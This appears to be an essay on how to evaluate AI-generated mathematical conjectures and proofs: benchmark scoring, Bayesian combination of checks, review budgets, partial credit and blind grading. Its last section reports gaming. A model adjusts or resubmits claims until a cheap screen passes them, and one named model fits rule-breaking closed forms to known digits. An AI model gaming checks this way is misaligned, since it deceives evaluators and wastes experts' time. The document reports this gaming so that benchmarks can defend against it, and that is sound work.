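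The third round of First Proof, in October 2026, had separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution. According to First Proof (2026), the ProofCouncil system solved nine of the ten problems, but a third of its answers got a negative average score for exposition. GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven, and the referees judged the citations adequate in only four of its ten solutions. The correctness score is enough for someone who only wants to know whether a lemma is true, but a journal editor also has to consider exposition and attribution.

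A count of solved problems also combines results that differ in how complete they are and how well they have been checked. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems in its October release, and solutions to special cases of another 27%. They wrote that four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, recommends separating the theorem, its proof, its origin and its independent verification from the publicity before judging such an announcement. The form makes much the same separation for a conjecture.

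### How evidence combines

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a check should change an evaluator's confidence that a conjecture is true. It is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that the conjecture is true divided by the chance that it is false:

$$\text{odds after the check}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{P(\text{result}\mid\text{true})}{P(\text{result}\mid\text{false})}$$

The fraction on the right, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more likely the result is if the conjecture is true than if it is false.

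Suppose a conjecture has a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4. It passes a check that 95% of true conjectures and 10% of false ones pass. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.10, or 9.5, so the odds become 9.5 to 4 and the chance rises to 70%. If the conjecture had failed, the ratio would have been 0.05/0.90, or 1/18, and the chance would have dropped to 1.4%.

A pass means little if false conjectures usually pass too. The trained search found 29% of textbook counterexamples and missed the other 71%, so the ratio of a true conjecture's chance of passing to a false one's is only 1/0.71, or 1.4. For a proof that OSVerify passes, the ratio is about 4.3, based on the error rates from its smaller test. A confirmed counterexample has a ratio of zero, so no other evidence can outweigh it.

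This calculation covers only the chance that the conjecture is true. Novelty and significance are separate questions, and being new or important doesn't make the conjecture more likely to be true.

### Checks that share a cause of error

With two checks, it is tempting to multiply their likelihood ratios. Two checks with a ratio of 9.5 would give about 90, which raises a 20% chance to 96%. But the second ratio has to take the first result into account:

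$$\frac{P(\text{second pass}\mid\text{first pass, true})}{P(\text{second pass}\mid\text{first pass, false})}$$

For example, if the derivation and the simulation use the same misread definition, the second ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 70%.

Most pairs of checks fall in between. Suppose half of the false conjectures that pass the first check do so for a reason that also gets them through the second, and the other half pass the second 10% of the time. Then 55% of the false conjectures that pass the first check also pass the second. If true conjectures still pass 95% of the time, the second ratio is 0.95/0.55, or about 1.7, and the chance that the conjecture is true rises from 70% to 80%.

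Shared errors also limit how much confidence any number of checks can provide. If 2% of false conjectures would pass every available check, the combined ratio can't exceed 50, and an evaluator who starts at 20% confidence could never get above 93%. For the same reason, a long numerical match deserves less weight than the false-match formula suggests. The polynomial for self-avoiding walks was wrong even though it had about five digits to spare, for a nominal ratio of 100,000.

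Nobody knows these probabilities exactly for a new conjecture. A practical substitute is to write next to each passed check the mistake that could have produced the pass if the conjecture were false. Passes that share a mistake should count roughly as one.

### An illustrative review budget

The same arithmetic shows how much expert time a screen can save. In an invented example, a model proposes 100 conjectures, of which 20 are sound, meaning that an expert who reviewed them fully would accept them. Each full review takes ten hours. Without a screen, the experts spend 1,000 hours to find the 20 sound conjectures, or 50 hours for each.

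An automatic screen passes 19 of the 20 sound conjectures (95%) and eight of the 80 unsound ones (10%), so 27 reach the experts. Reviewing them takes 270 hours, or about 14 hours for each sound conjecture that passes. The screen also rejects one sound conjecture.

A second screen with the same pass rates helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If their errors are independent, the second screen removes about seven of the remaining eight unsound conjectures and wrongly rejects about one more sound one. If their errors are fully correlated, the same 27 conjectures pass both screens.

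| Screening | Reach experts (20 sound in 100) | Hours per sound conjecture | Reach experts (2 sound in 100) | Hours per sound conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
| One screen | 27 | 14 | 11.7 | 62 |
| Two independent screens | 18.9 | 10 | 2.8 | 15 |
| Two fully correlated screens | 27 | 14 | 11.7 | 62 |

In the first case, the independent second screen saves about 82 hours of expert time. It is worth running if it takes less than about three hours for each of the 27 conjectures and losing another sound one is acceptable.

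When only two conjectures in 100 are sound, 84% of those that pass the same screen and reach the experts are unsound, compared with 30% before. The second independent screen is now far more useful, because it cuts the expert reviewing needed to find each sound conjecture to a quarter.

The lower rate may be closer to practice if "sound" includes being new and worth having. That rate was 6.5% in the Erdős project, even after an AI filter. Feng and colleagues also set aside 12 answers as ambiguous, for example because the question was open-ended. A realistic budget needs time for such cases, which a simple pass rate leaves out.

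### The form filled in for an invented conjecture

In a made-up example, irregular tiles of one shape land at random on a long strip until no more fit. A model generates the conjecture that, as the strip gets longer, the uncovered share tends to 1 − π²/12, or 0.17753297. The derivation assumes that once a tile has landed, the parts of the strip on either side of it fill independently. This gives a recurrence, which computes a strip's uncovered share from those of shorter strips, and the formula is the recurrence's limit.

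| Entry | Result | Method | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | Version 2: the uncovered share tends to 1 − π²/12 | A person compared it with the rules of the process | Whether the treatment of the strip's ends matters |
| Cases tested | Not done | – | Exact values for short strips |
| Numerical agreement | Eight digits | Ran the recurrence up to length 100,000 | The recurrence uses the same assumption as the formula |
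| Simulation | 0.1776 ± 0.0002 | 100 strips of length 10,000, with a program written from the rules alone | Differences smaller than about 0.0004 |
| Argument | The formula follows if the two sides fill independently | A person checked the algebra | The independence step, which a model tried and failed to prove |
| Novelty | No earlier statement found | Searched mathematics and physics under three names | Unpublished work |
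| Significance | One expert would use it as a test case, the other considers it minor | Asked the two separately | Uses outside the experts' field |

The eight matching digits in the table show only that the model found the recurrence's limit correctly. They don't test the doubtful step, because if the two sides of a tile affect each other, the recurrence and the formula are wrong in the same way and still agree.

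The simulation doesn't use the assumption, so it is better evidence despite having fewer digits. Suppose the evaluator starts at 20% and guesses that a wrong formula would have come this close about one time in five. The likelihood ratio is then about 5, and the chance becomes 56%. The verdict could read:

> The statement is precise and apparently new. It agrees with an independent simulation to three digits, but the formula depends on an independence assumption that nobody has proved or tested directly. The conjecture is slightly more likely to be true than false.

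The next check worth doing is to list every order in which tiles can land on short strips, perhaps up to length 12, and compare the exact uncovered shares with the recurrence. This takes an afternoon of programming and tests the independence assumption directly. More digits from the recurrence would take almost no effort, but their likelihood ratio is about 1. Reducing the simulation's error to a tenth would take 100 times as many samples, and an expert might need days to study the independence step.

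If a false assumption had a 5% chance of surviving this test, a pass would have a likelihood ratio of 20 and would raise the chance to 96%. A single mismatch would refute the derivation. The limit could still be right by accident, but the simulation would then be its only support.

### Partial credit

A benchmark has to turn many answers into a ranking, so it can't avoid scores altogether. A common compromise is partial credit, where an incomplete answer earns some of the points.

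The benchmark by Miao and colleagues tests whether AI systems can prove 51 published results, mostly about optimization. Each result has six to 17 hidden checkpoints, with weights that add up to 100. An AI reviewer grades the claims at each checkpoint from 0 to 4. The scoring program then reduces the credit for a step that relies on an unproved one and subtracts points for any further gaps. The reviewer separately decides whether each proof is complete.

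| System | Average score out of 100 | Complete proofs out of 51 |
|---|---|---|
| A single prompt | 59 | 11 |
| A prompt asking the model to check itself | 61 | 14 |
| QED (an AI agent) | 62 | 9 |
| PACE | 75 | 20 |

PACE leads on both average score and number of complete proofs. QED has a higher average score than the two simple prompts but fewer complete proofs than either, so a user choosing among those three could reasonably prefer QED for material to build on and a simple prompt for finished proofs.

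How much credit an unfinished argument deserves is a matter of judgment, and grading schemes vary a lot. The grading instructions in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) give one point out of seven for substantial progress that the marking scheme names, and generally nothing for restating the problem. *QED-Nano* (2026) allows some credit for a plausible step with too little justification, but not for a bare assertion. *FrontierScience* (2026) counts at least 7 points out of 10 as a success, so an answer can succeed without its most important step if that step is worth three points or less.

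The number of proved lemmas is a poor guide to progress. Among the attempts that Jenne and colleagues classed as unresolved in their third pass, those with more proved claims were no more likely to lead to a solution in the next pass. These attempts contained a median of eight statements with proofs and gave the impression that a solution was close, but one later attempt reported that the central inequality of an earlier one was false.

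It seems best to give a conjecture credit for results that would still hold if the rest failed. A proved special case or a confirmed bound is useful on its own, but a proof with nine routine steps done and the tenth missing may not be.

### Blind grading and random samples

Graders may be lenient towards a famous system or harsh towards any AI, so most careful tests hide the source of each answer. In First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), about 30 referees graded double blind. Miao and colleagues also hid whether each system had accepted its own answer, which could have influenced the reviewer.

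*RMA* (2026) describes a test with hidden names, a random order and at least three experts for each problem. The test counts an answer as correct only if all the experts agree that it is, and as inconclusive if they disagree. This rule guards well against accepting a wrong proof but will leave many correct ones undecided. If each of three experts independently accepts a correct proof 90% of the time, all three accept it only 73% of the time.

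AI graders are cheaper than human graders but tend to be generous. *QEDBench* (2026) found that some gave higher scores than humans did. The largest average gap was 0.36, for Llama 4 Maverick, now an old model, on a scale where the best solver averaged 0.91. In newer results from Miao and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra matched the human score on 13 of 18 attempts at open problems and was never off by more than one point. But when they tested weakened versions of PACE on one problem, GPT-6 Astra gave a higher score than the human in four of five cases, twice by two points.

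A benchmark can save expert time by having an AI grade every conjecture and experts fully review a random sample. If experts review 40 of 400 accepted conjectures and find 30 sound, the estimated share is 75%, with a standard error of about seven percentage points. That is precise enough to tell a good system from a bad one but not to rank two similar ones. The sample should also include some rejected conjectures, because reviewing only accepted ones can't show how many sound conjectures were rejected.

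A sample chosen for its successes can't give a success rate. Adamczewski and Bloom note in *FrontierMath Erdős* that AI successes are usually announced without the number of problems attempted. Their benchmark fixes 68 open Erdős problems in advance and gives each model $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3%, and the four other models solved none. OpenAI's 372 problems out of about 4,000 give a rate of roughly 9%, but this isn't comparable to the benchmark results because Bloom chose the 68 problems partly for their difficulty.

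### Claims made to pass the cheap checks

A screen's measured pass rates apply only to conjectures that haven't been adjusted to pass it. Suppose a model receives the screen's decisions and can submit ten slightly different versions of each conjecture. If each version of an unsound conjecture has an independent 10% chance of passing, 65% of unsound conjectures will pass at least once. In the budget above, with 20 sound conjectures in 100, the experts would receive 52 unsound conjectures instead of eight, along with all 20 sound ones. Each sound conjecture would take 36 hours instead of 14, and the likelihood ratio of a pass would fall from 9.5 to about 1.5.

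Something similar happens when models fit closed forms to known digits, as GPT-5.6 Sol often did on HorizonMath. Wang and colleagues report 16 rule-breaking matches from this model at its maximum setting and 50 when it ran in Codex. Being able to run code may have made it easier to fit formulas to the target, but the two runs also differed in other ways.

The most direct protection is to keep at least one check hidden from the system that writes the conjectures and to record every version it tried. Penalizing wrong answers can also help. First Proof introduced negative scores in its third round so that a wrong answer would score worse than no answer, and Anthropic's system left some problems unanswered. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one earns, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

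The penalty must be larger when experts review only a sample. If they fully review 10% of the accepted claims, a bad claim goes undetected nine times out of ten, so the penalty for a detected bad claim must be more than nine times the reward for an accepted claim.

A benchmark for conjectures should penalize false entries in the form, such as a reported search that never took place or a step listed as proved that has no proof. It should not heavily penalize conjectures that turn out to be false, because they may still have been reasonable to propose, and heavy penalties would favour safe, uninteresting statements.
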